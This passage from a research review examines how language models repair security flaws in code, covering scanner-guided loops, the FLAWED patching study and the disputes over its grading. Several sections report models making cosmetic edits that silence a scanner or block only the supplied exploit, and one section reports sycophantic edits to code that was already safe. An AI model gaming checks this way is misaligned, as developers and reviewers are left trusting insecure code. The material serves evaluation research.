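| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8 / −4.1 | +29.7 / −4.6 | +48.4 / +9.1 |
| Comment | +24.7 / 0.0 | +28.8 / +0.5 | +12.3 / −6.8 |
| Steering | +21.9 / −2.7 | +25.1 / −4.1 | +47.0 / **+11.9** |

All 12 gains in clean programs are statistically significant, but only the two gains in bold are significant for secure programs. The share of secure programs fell in seven of the 12 cases, though not significantly. Someone who graded these strategies only with the scanners would conclude that every strategy worked on every model.

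False alarms explain much of the gap, so not all of it reflects hidden weaknesses. Without guidance, 52.5% of DeepSeek's programs worked and were secure, but only 10.0% worked and were clean, meaning they had no scanner warnings. So for at least 42.5% of tasks, DeepSeek wrote a working, secure program that still carried a warning. Rewriting such a program to remove the warning raises the clean count without improving security.

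Broken programs account for more of the gap. FDSP with Semgrep cut the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's programs with a Semgrep warning from 74.0% to 1.4%, but 52.0% of the model's programs ended up unflagged and broken. PromSec, the method that uses Bandit only as a score, did worse, leaving only 1.4% of the model's programs working.

Repair loops also optimise against the scanner, trying edits until it reports nothing and keeping the first that succeeds. That edit may be a full repair or a cosmetic change, and the cosmetic change is often easier to write. Allowing more attempts gives the model more chances to find a cosmetic change. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the loop accepts any edit that clears the warning. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people or systems aim for it directly.

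With DeepSeek, Self-Refine raised the share of clean programs by 16.4 points and the share of secure ones by 11.0. These two gains are much closer together than FDSP's or Steering's, as expected from a method that does not target the scanner's warnings. Self-Refine also produced nearly as many secure programs as Steering (63.5% against 64.4%), so much of Steering's benefit did not require a scanner. However, Self-Refine used 18.3 times the output tokens of unguided writing, compared with 1.7 times for Steering.

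The same bias was already visible in FDSP's original evaluation. Alrashedy and colleagues graded the repairs with Bandit, which had guided them, and with CodeQL, which had not. These are GPT-4's results, with the percentage of programs that Bandit flagged followed by the percentage that CodeQL flagged:

| Benchmark | Before repair | GPT-4 asked to check its own code | FDSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSecEval | 38.2 / 10.1 | 35.3 / 4.7 | 6.0 / 6.7 |
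| SecurityEval | 34.7 / 12.4 | 21.4 / 5.8 | 4.1 / 8.3 |
| PythonSecurityEval | 40.2 / 17.9 | 25.1 / 9.6 | 7.4 / 7.7 |

FDSP did far better on all three benchmarks than simply asking the model to look for security problems when measured with Bandit, but worse on two of them when measured with CodeQL. With the study's two weaker models, FDSP was ahead in five of six comparisons using CodeQL, but by smaller margins than with Bandit. CodeQL is also an imperfect measure, and it initially flagged far fewer programs, so its figures had less room to fall. The study didn't test whether the repaired programs worked. The journal version, *Leveraging Static Analysis for Feedback-Driven Security Patching in LLM-Generated Code* (Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues, 2025), reports reductions of up to 33% with Bandit and 12% with CodeQL.

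Adding a second scanner only partly solves the problem of using the same scanner to guide and judge a repair. When Lunghi and colleagues guided a model with Semgrep, Bandit's warnings also fell, but the two tools share rules for the most common patterns in these benchmarks, including `eval` and unsafe XML parsing. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the program is secure.

### How many findings were merely silenced

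For every case in which a Semgrep rule had interrupted Steering, Lunghi and colleagues compared the final program with the unguided one for the same task to see what happened to the finding. Each case pairs one program with one rule. The counts below cover all three benchmarks.

| Model | Cases | Solved | Silenced | Broke the program | Already broken | Did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 106 | 1 | 9 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
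| Qwen2.5-72B | 320 | 15 | 20 | 51 | 30 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 354 | 64 | 28 | 32 | 10 | 220 |

"Did nothing" means that the rule still fires or that the unguided program was already secure. "Silenced", the category closest to a partial fix, made up 8.6 to 12.1% of cases on RiskyPy, depending on the model.

Most of the cases counted in that percentage are ones where nothing was repaired. For someone who has just received a clean re-scan of a working program, the relevant cases are the initially insecure programs that worked and did not trigger the rule after the repair attempt. Of these, 9 of 10 were still insecure for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, 20 of 35 for Qwen2.5-72B and 28 of 92 for DeepSeek. The numbers are small, and several cases can come from the same task, but they suggest that a clean re-scan is more reliable when a better model made the repair.

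Both counts are upper bounds on partial fixes, because a finding also counts as silenced when the program has an unrelated flaw elsewhere. This probably happened often, since 34 of the 57 silenced cases fall under the rule about XML parsers. The usual fix there is to replace the parser with a hardened one, which is unlikely to be done only partially.

The judge's mistakes could make the figure too high or too low. For example, if it misses a remaining weakness, a silenced finding counts as solved. To check the judge, two software engineering experts labelled the same 50 RiskyPy programs as secure or insecure. They agreed on only 33 (66%), and one called 30 programs secure while the other called 17 secure. The judge agreed with each expert somewhat more often (74% and 72%), and it matched them on about 85% of the programs where they agreed. The judge is therefore about as dependable as a human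 expert on this task, but the experts often disagreed. Random errors in its labels would also tend to make real differences between strategies harder to detect, which may partly explain why so few of the security gains were significant.

### Overcompliance

A model can also err by changing code it should have left alone, which Lunghi and colleagues call overcompliance. Their main example is the BaxBench network setting from the first section, which the models removed in 79 of 83 cases despite instructions to put the task first. Two of the three models never kept it. Semgrep flags the setting with the warning that running the app this way "could expose the server publicly". That is good advice for a developer's laptop, but not for a server that outsiders have to reach.

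With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's BaxBench applications that both worked and withstood the exploits fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. An evaluation based only on attacks would count the change as progress, because the share that the exploits could break into also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%. Exploits fail against a server that can't be reached, but such a server also fails the functional tests, so the share of applications that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%.

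Models do not follow every finding. Another Semgrep rule flags requests to web addresses that the program computes as it runs, which many RiskyPy tasks require. DeepSeek kept the flagged behavior in 53.4% of those cases. The difference may arise because a request to a computed address is often the program's whole purpose, while a network setting looks incidental. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that telling the model to ignore conflicting findings is not enough, and that such findings should be filtered out before the model receives them.

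Models seem much more likely to reject false alarms when they only have to judge whether code is vulnerable. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave eleven model configurations C and C++ functions to judge, along with notes from a static analyzer, some deliberately false. A false claim that a safety check was missing never significantly reduced a model's accuracy, because the model would look for the check, find it and dismiss the note. But a false claim that a check was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by 13 to 19 percentage points for four of the seven models in the study's replication. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

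The contrast with BaxBench may come from the task. A model auditing a function has to decide whether the note is true, while a model writing code can satisfy the scanner without deciding that. The results on false assurances are more worrying for repair loops, because a second model reviewing a repair may stop looking if it learns that the scanner now considers the code safe. Liu and Gao tested specific claims about particular lines, not scans that simply found nothing, so nobody has yet shown that a clean re-scan has this effect. They found that cautionary instructions in the prompt did not reliably help. Having deepseek-chat check each claim against the code in a separate step raised its accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%, but the gain for another model was half as large and not statistically significant.

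## Which warnings do models repair fully, and which only halfway?

Models almost always repair database queries open to injection, because they can replace them with a standard safe form. They do much worse when the code needs a check it never had, such as a limit on where a link may redirect. This contrast comes from small experiments and has exceptions.

### A repair test with a two-part score

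*Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (Rashidi, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 21 short programs in Python, JavaScript, Go and Java. Each program had one well-known vulnerability, and together they covered 12 CWE classes. The models received a neutral instruction to fix the security vulnerability and return the corrected code, without a scanner finding. The seven models, drawn from a pool that included Codestral, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Tencent's Hy3, produced 131 scored repairs.

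Each program came with two regular expressions, or text search patterns. One matched the insecure code that a fix must remove, and the other matched the secure code that it must add. For example, if a program stored passwords with MD5, a fast hash function that lets attackers test guesses quickly, a repair succeeded only if it replaced MD5 with a strong password hash such as bcrypt.

| Insecure pattern | Secure pattern | Share of repairs | Number |
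|---|---|---|---|
| Gone | Present | 77% | 101 |
| Gone | Absent | 16% | About 21 |
| Still there | Present or absent | 7% | About 9 |

A scanner that checked only for the insecure pattern would have passed about 93% of these programs, but only 77% met both conditions. The success rate ranged from 52% for the weakest model to 90% for the strongest.

Rashidi describes the 16% as partial fixes and gives the example of a repair that deletes the MD5 call and stores the password in plain text. That edit makes the program less secure, so it is better described as a new weakness. The 16% therefore includes several kinds of bad repair.

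### Substitutions and added checks

The next table combines Rashidi's results for programs with the same weakness.

| Weakness | What a full fix does | Programs | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable random numbers | Substitutes a cryptographic generator | 2 | 12 of 12 |
| Any website may read the server's replies | Names the permitted sites | 1 | 7 of 7 |
| SQL injection | Substitutes a parameterised query | 4 | 27 of 28 |
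| Hard-coded credential | Reads the secret from outside the code | 2 | 10 of 11 |
| Server fetches any address a user supplies | Adds a check on the address | 1 | 4 of 5 |
| Command injection | Keeps user input away from the shell | 2 | 10 of 13 |
| Login token with an unchecked signature | Turns the check on | 1 | 5 of 7 |
| Cross-site scripting | Escapes the user's text | 1 | 5 of 7 |
| MD5 for passwords | Substitutes a strong password hash | 3 | 13 of 21 |
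| Unsafe deserialization | Substitutes a safe way to load data | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Path traversal | Adds a check on the file path | 2 | 6 of 13 |
| Open redirect | Adds a check on the destination | 1 | 0 of 3 |

Rashidi's explanation is that some weaknesses have one standard replacement, which a model can recognise and insert, while others need a check that the model has to think of. The models succeeded in 52 of 61 attempts (85%) at fixes that used the standard replacements, which were parameterised queries, password hashes and random number generators. They succeeded in 10 of 21 (48%) at fixes that needed a check on a redirect, fetched address or file path, but those 21 attempts involved only four programs. The models repaired the Python path traversal program in 2 of 7 attempts.

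Two results do not fit the explanation. Replacing MD5, a substitution, succeeded only 62% of the time, while the check on fetched addresses, an addition, succeeded in 4 of 5 attempts. Lack of knowledge can't easily explain the MD5 result, because when Rashidi asked models to write password storage from scratch in Python, JavaScript and Go, all 41 samples used a strong hash. The models may change less when they edit existing code, or the regular expressions may have rejected some good repairs.

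Rashidi also states that the same classes are easy or hard to repair in all four languages. The experiment is too small to establish that, since only one program was in Go and the only open redirect was in Python.

*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) gives the contrast some support. It reports repair rates from 0% for improper input validation to 45% for infinite loops. For permission problems, 35% of the patches worked but were insecure, three times the overall rate. Repairs for both input validation and permission problems often require new checks.

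*Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026), which studied models writing new code, suggests why such checks might be difficult. The researchers trained classifiers on the models' internal states to predict insecure code. The classifiers did best on weaknesses where the secure version inserts a guard between user input and a dangerous operation, and worst where it changes a single setting. The study's explanation is that a guard changes the shape of the whole function, so the model has to commit to it before it starts writing. If repair works similarly, a model that starts by copying the old function may already be past the point where it could add the guard.

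### Why the 16% is uncertain

A regular expression can reject a good repair because programmers can write the same protection in many ways. *Not Just Any Example* (2026) found this in real patches. For example, a patch can stop a program from copying too much data by either rejecting an oversized length or reducing it to the maximum, and a pattern written for one would miss the other.

The same could happen with an open redirect. A pattern might recognize only a list of permitted sites and miss a fix that always redirects to the home page. With only three attempts, one narrow pattern could account for the 0% success rate.

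Rashidi treats a repair as insecure if it removes permission for all websites to read the server's replies but names no permitted site. Whether that is correct depends on the library. Browsers block such reads by default, so deleting the permission is secure, although it may break a legitimate site. With the Flask-CORS library, however, leaving out the list of permitted sites allows every site.

Regular expressions can also accept a bad repair. As Rashidi notes, a program can use bcrypt and still store the result badly. The path check in plexus-utils let attackers write to directories with similar names, and a check like it could also match the secure pattern. The scoring did not involve running or attacking the programs. The 16% figure is too high if the scoring rejected many good repairs, and too low if it accepted many inadequate defences.

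### Repairing code from real conversations

Belozerov and colleagues confirmed 56 weaknesses in 48 C, C++ and C# files from developers' conversations with ChatGPT. In September 2025, they asked three models to find the security issues in each file, give their CWE numbers and return corrected code. They did not tell the models what the scanners had found, and they checked the answers by hand.

| Model | Weaknesses reported | Weaknesses repaired | Not repaired | Neither reported nor repaired |
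|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46 | 42 (75%) | 14 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 44 (79%) | 12 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 45 | 43 (77%) | 13 | 9 |

In 29 of the 39 failures, the model's response never mentioned the weakness, so the main difficulty was detecting it. A scanner finding might have helped in these cases. Belozerov and colleagues propose adding scanner messages and line numbers to the prompt as a future experiment.

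The results give little evidence that adding checks is especially hard for models. Fifteen of the weaknesses involved improper input validation, and the models repaired them in 36 of 45 attempts (80%), slightly above their overall rate of 77%. All three models repaired the path traversal weakness in C# but failed to repair the two in C++, although three scanners had flagged each of those. Both C++ warnings were on line 78 of a user-supplied file, so they may come from two versions of the same program.

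When asked to look for any problem, the models reported more problems in every file than the scanners had. Belozerov and colleagues did not check most of these extra reports, and some were clearly wrong. For example, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each assigned four CWE numbers to a single harmless line that wrote a fixed message to the error log.

The models also edited code that was already safe. One function copied data into memory and correctly limited the amount. GPT-5 added protection against a hypothetical integer overflow, and Claude Opus 4.1 added redundant checks even though it judged the function safe. Belozerov and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy, a model's tendency to give users what they seem to expect.

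Stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, are now available and would probably do better on the same files, partly because the files are public and may have entered their training data. *SecProbe* (2026) tested coding agents on a harder set of 353 tasks, in which they had to identify and repair vulnerabilities. No configuration fully passed more than 30% of the tasks. GLM-5.3 reached 28% and GPT-5.6 Sol 26%. Average scores ranged from 51 to 76 out of 100, depending on the model and its software, so the agents often made progress without completing the repair.

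### Does the prompt make models stop at the finding?

The simplest explanation for a partial fix is that the model repaired only what the prompt named. If the prompt names a hard-coded password, the host key check isn't part of the request. The study by Belozerov and colleagues is consistent with this, because models asked for every problem did not stop at one. But the study had no comparison group that received a single finding.

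*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from newer agents, although these agents wrote new code rather than repairing old code. They filled in missing parts of real C and C++ projects that contained similar insecure code elsewhere. When an agent reproduced the known vulnerability, the researchers asked it in the same conversation whether its code contained any bugs.

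| Agent | Identified the vulnerability when asked | Warned about it without being asked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 12% |
| GLM 5.3 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0% |

The agents could often recognise the problem but rarely mentioned it unprompted. The researchers asked this question only about vulnerable code, so the percentages do not show how often the agents would have reported bugs in secure code. This limitation matters to anyone adding a review step, because the older models' answers included false alarms.

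When the researchers asked the agents why they had written the code that way, the agents answered in about three-quarters of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. A model repairing one line might likewise treat the insecure line next to it as intentional. A general reminder about security reduced the influence of insecure similar code but did not remove it. With the reminder, all of GPT-5.6 Sol's code was secure when the similar code was secure, but only 68% was secure when the similar code was not.

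The closest test of different repair prompts is much older. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) tested three prompts with GitHub's Copilot Chat on 90 pieces of Python and JavaScript code containing 295 weaknesses.

| Prompt | Weaknesses gone after a re-scan |
|---|---|
| The built-in `/fix` command | 19.3% |
| Asks whether there is a security weakness and requests a fix | 31.8% |
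| Includes the scanner warnings and requests fixes | 55.5% |

In *Code Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Model using Context-Aware Prompt Tuning* (2024), Copilot repaired 15% of vulnerabilities when given no security information and 20% when told that a vulnerability existed. Giving it the exact CWE details more than doubled the 15% rate.

Models therefore seem better at repairing a problem when the prompt includes the specific finding. Neither experiment tested what happens to a related weakness that the prompt leaves out. The 2023 study also re-scanned the code with the same scanners that had supplied the warnings, which favours the prompt containing those warnings.

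No published experiment seems to compare a prompt containing one finding with a request to review the whole file while keeping the program and model the same. Such an experiment would need programs with two known weaknesses, only one of them reported, and would need to attack both after the repair. It should also count unnecessary edits, since a broader request could produce many.

A wider task may also make repairs less reliable. *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (Cheng, 2026) used functional tests and exploits to check repairs to model-written web applications. Repairs were most trustworthy for single files and least trustworthy for whole projects. However, tests can fail in more places in a whole project, so this doesn't prove that asking for a wider review makes each repair worse.

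### Is an addition harder than a replacement?

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) examined 170 programs that agents had repaired or rewritten and that passed functional checks but were insecure. All the agents used the outdated GPT-4o-mini. In the largest group, with 42 cases, the agent kept a dangerous function call that it should have replaced. Agents often renamed variables or added a length check but left the call alone. These cases suggest that additions are not the main problem, since the agents also failed to make a needed substitution.

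In another 36 cases, the agent added an incomplete defence. One patch, for example, restricted which commands a program could run but still ran them in a way that allowed injection. In 22 cases, the agent left out a required protection, mostly in tasks based on real vulnerabilities, which more often needed new security logic.

These counts cannot show which type of repair is harder. The researchers selected cases using Bandit's warnings and a score based on dangerous calls near user input. Both methods detect a leftover call more easily than a missing check, so the sample probably contains too few cases of missing checks.

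A model's success at a repair may depend more on how many separate changes it needs than on whether any of them adds code. *Defects4C* (2025) found that successful vulnerability repairs tended to be simple changes to one or two lines. Models struggled with patches that covered several functions, but they also rarely made repairs that required deleting code. *Why LLMs Fail* likewise found a modest correlation between the size of the human patch and the difficulty of the repair.

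*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives an example from Apache Batik, a library for SVG images. Batik's XML parser followed references to outside files, so an attacker could use a malicious image to read files from the computer that processed it. The repair required changes to both a parser setting and a dependency, which is other software that Batik uses. None of the models made both changes, and most changed only the parser setting.

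The SSH script also needs two changes, one for the password and one for the host key. A model that can make either change alone may still fail to make both. This explanation fits the script better than the contrast between additions and substitutions, because replacing `AutoAddPolicy` with `RejectPolicy` is a substitution.

### When the code lacks the necessary facts

Some repairs depend on information the model doesn't have. To repair an open redirect, it may need to know which outside sites users should be able to visit. *Defects4C* lists missing context, such as data structures and variables defined outside the function the model saw, as one reason repairs fail. An agent that can search the project may find these, but other facts, like the host key in the SSH example, may have to come from outside the project.

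Missing information also affects human reviewers. In *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, Belozerov and colleagues say that many of their code samples lacked the project context that would normally help with a security assessment. This was one reason manual review became the study's main bottleneck.

Bai and colleagues attributed 9 of their 170 cases to conditions that the task had not specified about the system where the program would run. For example, agents allowed access from any website or trusted input from another system without checking it. This was a small share, but many of the tasks were self-contained exercises, which depend less on outside information than a company's own systems do.

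A model may also guess missing information. All seven models passed Rashidi's test for restricting which websites could read the server's replies, but the test used a regular expression that could not distinguish a genuine site from an invented one. If a model wrote `https://example.com`, the repair could look secure while blocking the company's own website from reading the replies.

Hard-coded credentials are easier to repair because, as in the SSH script, the model can move the secret out of the code without supplying its value. Similarly, a repaired program can read the permitted redirect destinations from its configuration, as long as it refuses to redirect when that list is missing.

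The prompt can make it harder for a model to handle missing information. One prompt used in *VulnRepairEval* (2025) requires the model to rely only on the supplied code and to return a patch with no explanations or notes. A model that needs a host key therefore cannot look for it or tell the developer outside the patch that the repair depends on it.

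## Do partial fixes persist when the model starts from a full vulnerability report?

Partial fixes are still common when a model starts from a full vulnerability report, although researchers disagree about how common. Such a report gives the model much more information than a scanner's one-line message. It explains the flaw and what an attacker can do with it, and it often comes with an exploit that the model can run against its own patch. The weakness that remains after a full report is usually another path to the same flaw, whereas in the SSH script it was a second mistake that exposed the same password.

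In the repair loop, the exploit replaces the scanner warning as the sign that a patch is finished. But an exploit demonstrates only one way to reach a flaw, so an agent that keeps editing until the exploit fails may block only that one.

### The FLAWED study

In August 2026, the password manager company 1Password published a large test of this kind, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. The acronym refers to patches that look like fixes but contain defects. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two models patch six vulnerabilities in open-source software.

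| Software | What the vulnerability let an attacker do |
|---|---|
| Google Chrome | Escape the browser's sandbox, with some action by the user |
| Spring AI, a Java framework | Run code without logging in |
| Linux kernel ("Copy Fail") | Gain higher privileges from an ordinary local account |
| Apache ActiveMQ, a message broker | Run code after logging in |
| Exim, a mail server | Run code without logging in |
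| Gemini CLI, a coding agent | Run code by planting instructions in text that the agent reads |

The researchers deliberately chose six hard cases, each of which required the maintainers to change several files, functions or code paths. All six vulnerabilities were less than two months old when the work began on May 20, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

The models were ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with the looser restrictions that their makers offer to approved security researchers. For each vulnerability, the team wrote nine prompts that differed in how much they said and how accurate they were. The models worked in one of three modes, in which they wrote a patch in one go, revised it with a validator's help, or explored the project freely. Twenty attempts at each combination of prompt and mode gave 540 patches per model and vulnerability, or 6,480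 in all. The team excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the maintainers' fix, which left 6,080.

Each model graded its own patches in a fresh session and then the other model's, using the maintainers' patch as the reference. The researchers averaged the two sets of grades. The table below combines the results in 1Password's summary of the study, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), with a breakdown of the failures from TechRadar's *Shock horror*.

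| What the patch did | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Closed the vulnerability and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Closed the vulnerability but changed the program's behavior in unwanted ways | 20.1% |
| Closed the vulnerability but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the vulnerability open | 49.3% |
| Left the vulnerability open and added a new one | 2.2% |

News coverage focused on the 26.0% and on the sum of the last three rows, which 1Password gives as 53.9%. For partial fixes, the last two rows matter most because they cover the patches that left the original vulnerability open, about half of the total. A patch that rejects some valid input can still keep attackers out.

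The five classes do not separate failed fixes, which do not stop the supplied exploit, from partial fixes, which a reviewer is much more likely to approve by mistake.

Results also varied widely between vulnerabilities, so the averages depend heavily on which six the researchers picked and are not an estimate of how often models fail on vulnerabilities in general.

### Escaped characters in Spring AI

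The Spring AI vulnerability shows how a patch can stop a known attack without fixing its cause. The vulnerable code passed user input to an engine for SpEL, Spring's expression language. An unrestricted engine evaluates harmless expressions such as `2 + 3`, but it also lets expressions call Java classes, including the one that runs system commands.

The code below is a made-up example of the same kind of mistake, not code from Spring AI. A visitor supplies both `city` and `year` as text.

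```java
String filter = "#city == '" + city + "' and #year == " + year;
parser.parseExpression(filter).getValue(context);
```

A symptom fix could come about like this:

1. The exploit in the vulnerability report sends a city that contains a quotation mark. The mark ends the quoted text early, so the engine treats the rest of the input as part of the expression. That rest is a call that runs a system command.
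2. The model adds code that doubles every quotation mark in `city`. SpEL reads a doubled mark as an ordinary character, so the exploit fails.
3. The attacker puts the same call in `year`. The program doesn't place that value inside quotation marks, so the attacker has nothing to break out of, and the command runs.

The root-cause fix changes `context`, the object that determines what an expression may do. Spring's `SimpleEvaluationContext` doesn't let expressions refer to arbitrary Java classes, so neither input can run a command. A visitor could still enter `0 or true` as the year and get every record. That counts as a residual weakness if the neighbourhood that the evaluator declared includes it, which it should if some of the records are private.

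1Password's researchers report that, in the real case, both models often escaped selected characters and left the unrestricted engine in place. The researchers would have replaced it with a restricted engine. They call such patches fragile because other inputs might still reach the unrestricted engine, but they don't give an example of such an input. These patches therefore treat the symptom, but they haven't been shown to be partial fixes.

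The graders counted many fragile patches as successes. More than a third of the patches in the first two rows of the results blocked the path to the dangerous operation without removing the operation itself. If clean fixes were fragile as often as the others, only about 17% of all patches were clean and removed the cause.

### What wrong guidance does

The 26.0% figure is an average over prompts of mixed accuracy, some of them deliberately misleading. The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the prompt gave carefully checked information about the vulnerability and the right fix, and fell to 15% when it gave wrong information about the cause or the direction of the fix.

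In a revised edition of the paper, 24.7% of patches were clean when the prompt suggested no fix, but only 7.4% were clean when it suggested a plausible but wrong one, according to *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証* (山下, 2026), an article on the Japanese news site ITmedia. The models sometimes followed the wrong suggestion even after their own tool calls had returned information that contradicted it.

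Wrong guidance is a realistic risk because bug reports often give the wrong cause. A scanner's message can mislead a model in the same way, as happened with the BaxBench network setting. But misleading prompts can't explain most of the failures in this study, because more than two-thirds of the patches were not clean fixes even with vetted guidance.

The paper also describes failures that have little to do with the prompt, and 山下 mentions two of them. The models tended to close only the path the supplied test exercised and to miss a neighbouring path with the same flaw. They also focused on the immediate code and missed related code in other files. The plexus-utils and Apache Batik repairs in earlier sections failed in much the same ways.

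### How reliable are the grades?

The sharpest criticism of the grading is in flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post that accuses the company of deliberate deception. Its most useful points come from the paper's later pages, where the researchers list several problems with their own method.

The researchers' automated grader matched their manual review of patches only 65.9% of the time. Because there are five classes, some mismatches may concern whether a good fix changed the program's behavior, not whether it removed the vulnerability. Even so, a mismatch in about a third of cases is too high to justify reporting results to a tenth of a percentage point.

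The graders undercounted the patches that added a new vulnerability. The kernel maintainers' first fix for Copy Fail contained an off-by-one error (a count or limit that is wrong by one), which they corrected in the next commit. The graders had only the first fix as their reference. Of the 783 patches for this vulnerability, 248 repeated the maintainers' error, and the graders caught 24 of them. Counting the other 224 would raise the share of patches that added a new vulnerability from 4.5% to about 8%.

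The other error concerns a use-after-free flaw in Chrome, in which the program keeps using memory after releasing it. Around 40% of the patches that followed the correct overall design moved the flaw into a callback, a function that runs later, instead of removing it. The graders passed many of these patches as clean. These patches look like partial fixes, and grading them correctly would lower the 26.0% figure.

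Both documented errors made the models look better than they were, which counts against the view that the study was unfair to AI. The direction of the remaining errors is unknown.

Comparisons between prompts should be more reliable than the percentages, because the same graders judged every patch. flyingpenguin accepts that wrong guidance does real damage, but quotes the paper as showing a bigger drop, from 65.0% with correct guidance to 15.2% with wrong guidance. flyingpenguin doesn't say which prompts the 65.0% covers, so the figure is hard to reconcile with 1Password's 31%.

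The write-up is careless in other ways too. *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) lists arithmetic mistakes, a diagram that lacks the markings its caption describes, and a claim of "very little prior work" in a paper with only 19 references. The hypothesis also differs between versions. In the original paper, the team expected the models to fail or add vulnerabilities more than 30% of the time, but in the company's summary, it expected them to succeed more than 67% of the time.

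### Why 86% and 26% can both be right

Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, argued in September 2026 that the benchmark misrepresents AI patching. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's guide for OpenSSF, summarises the review's findings that some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or barred them from testing, and that the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits also reanalysed the results using a simpler measure and found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit.

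A patch that fully closes a vulnerability will block the supplied exploit, because the exploit depends on that vulnerability. But a patch can also block the exploit without fully repairing the code, by escaping one character or breaking the feature that the exploit uses. The share of patches that block the exploit is therefore at least as large as the share that are full repairs, and can be much larger, so 86% is an upper bound on full repairs. According to Wheeler, Trail of Bits also presents the figure as an upper bound and says it is far too generous as a measure of full repair.

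| | 86% | 26.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the known attack still work? | Is every known attack path closed, with nothing else broken? |
| Who or what decides | The supplied exploit | Two language models, comparing with the maintainers' fix |
| Patches counted | 3,067 | 6,080 |
| Main weakness | Passes symptom fixes and broken programs | The graders often disagree with human reviewers |

The graders judged that about 48% of patches closed the original vulnerability, including those that changed behavior or added a new flaw. If 86% of the same patches blocked the exploit, then roughly 38% stopped the known attack but left the vulnerability open in some other way. That would be the study's closest estimate of a partial-fix rate, but the true figure could be quite different because the recount covers only about half of the patches and the graders made many mistakes.

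*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a gap in the same direction. In research at Northwestern University, the newest Claude model tested stopped the crash for about 90% of bugs, but its patches passed the maintainers' own tests for only about 61%.

The complaint about settings is fair, though nobody can tell from these data how much the settings matter. The defaults were medium effort for ChatGPT 5.5 and high effort for Claude Opus 4.8. An agent that cannot run its patch is at a disadvantage, and few careful teams would work that way. But plenty of developers use the defaults and give the agent whatever theory of the bug they have.

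1Password revised the paper on October 26. The title now refers to "complex, novel vulnerabilities" instead of vulnerability patches in general, which is an improvement because much of the press coverage had left out that restriction. The 26.0% figure is unchanged, but in its summary the company now concedes that its constraints may have limited what the tools could produce, and asks whether stronger verification would change the outcome. The company also notes that Hoodlet, one of the three original authors, is not an author of the update.

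Results on a different set of vulnerabilities are better and improving, but some patches are still wrong. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* covers 63 vulnerabilities from AIxCC, a US government competition in automated security. In 2025, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly patched 33 of them, and about 62% of its candidate patches were correct. By early 2026, the best configurations correctly patched about 45, and about 80% of their candidates were correct.

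### Who has a stake in the result

Both sides of this dispute had a commercial interest in it. 1Password used the study to launch its new security research unit, Off-by-1 Labs, and a striking result draws attention to such a unit. Trail of Bits runs a patching programme with OpenAI, which makes one of the two models in the study. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how its engineers direct the AI, sort through the findings and work on fixes with maintainers. The programme covered 19 open-source projects in its first week.

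The FLAWED paper includes a case study of two patches from that programme, so Trail of Bits was also defending its own work. Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, says it was also the most recent former employer of all three FLAWED authors.

Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in how well their models score. 1Password asked both companies for comments and published Anthropic's. Anthropic recommended checking patches by running them instead of only reading them, and keeping human experts as the final reviewers.

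Others can check both the 248 repeated kernel errors and the 86% figure, because 1Password released all 6,480 patches.

### Incomplete patches by human developers

The FLAWED study has no human baseline, so it can't show that models patch worse than people do. flyingpenguin points out that the first human fix was defective in both of the projects where the paper allows a check. One case was the kernel's off-by-one error. The other was in freenginx, a web server project, whose maintainers replaced a fix from Trail of Bits with their own, which let a client crash the server. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that it isn't safe to use a maintainers' patch as the standard for a correct fix.

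AppSec Labs, a security testing firm, re-runs its original attack when a client says that a weakness is fixed. Of 1,159 claimed fixes that got a definite verdict, 73.0% passed and 15.2% had not fixed the weakness at all. The 73.0% is the closest available counterpart to the 86%, because it also depends on repeating a known attack. The comparison doesn't show that models do better, because the weaknesses were different, clients asked for a retest of only a quarter of their findings, and some clients may have used AI to write the fixes.

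Netlas' *When Patches Fail* (2025) measures incomplete patches by counting those that later needed another fix, and puts the share at 15.5% of security patches. This count includes only gaps that somebody noticed later, whereas the FLAWED graders examined every patch immediately, alongside a reference fix. The figure for human-written patches would probably be higher under the same scrutiny.

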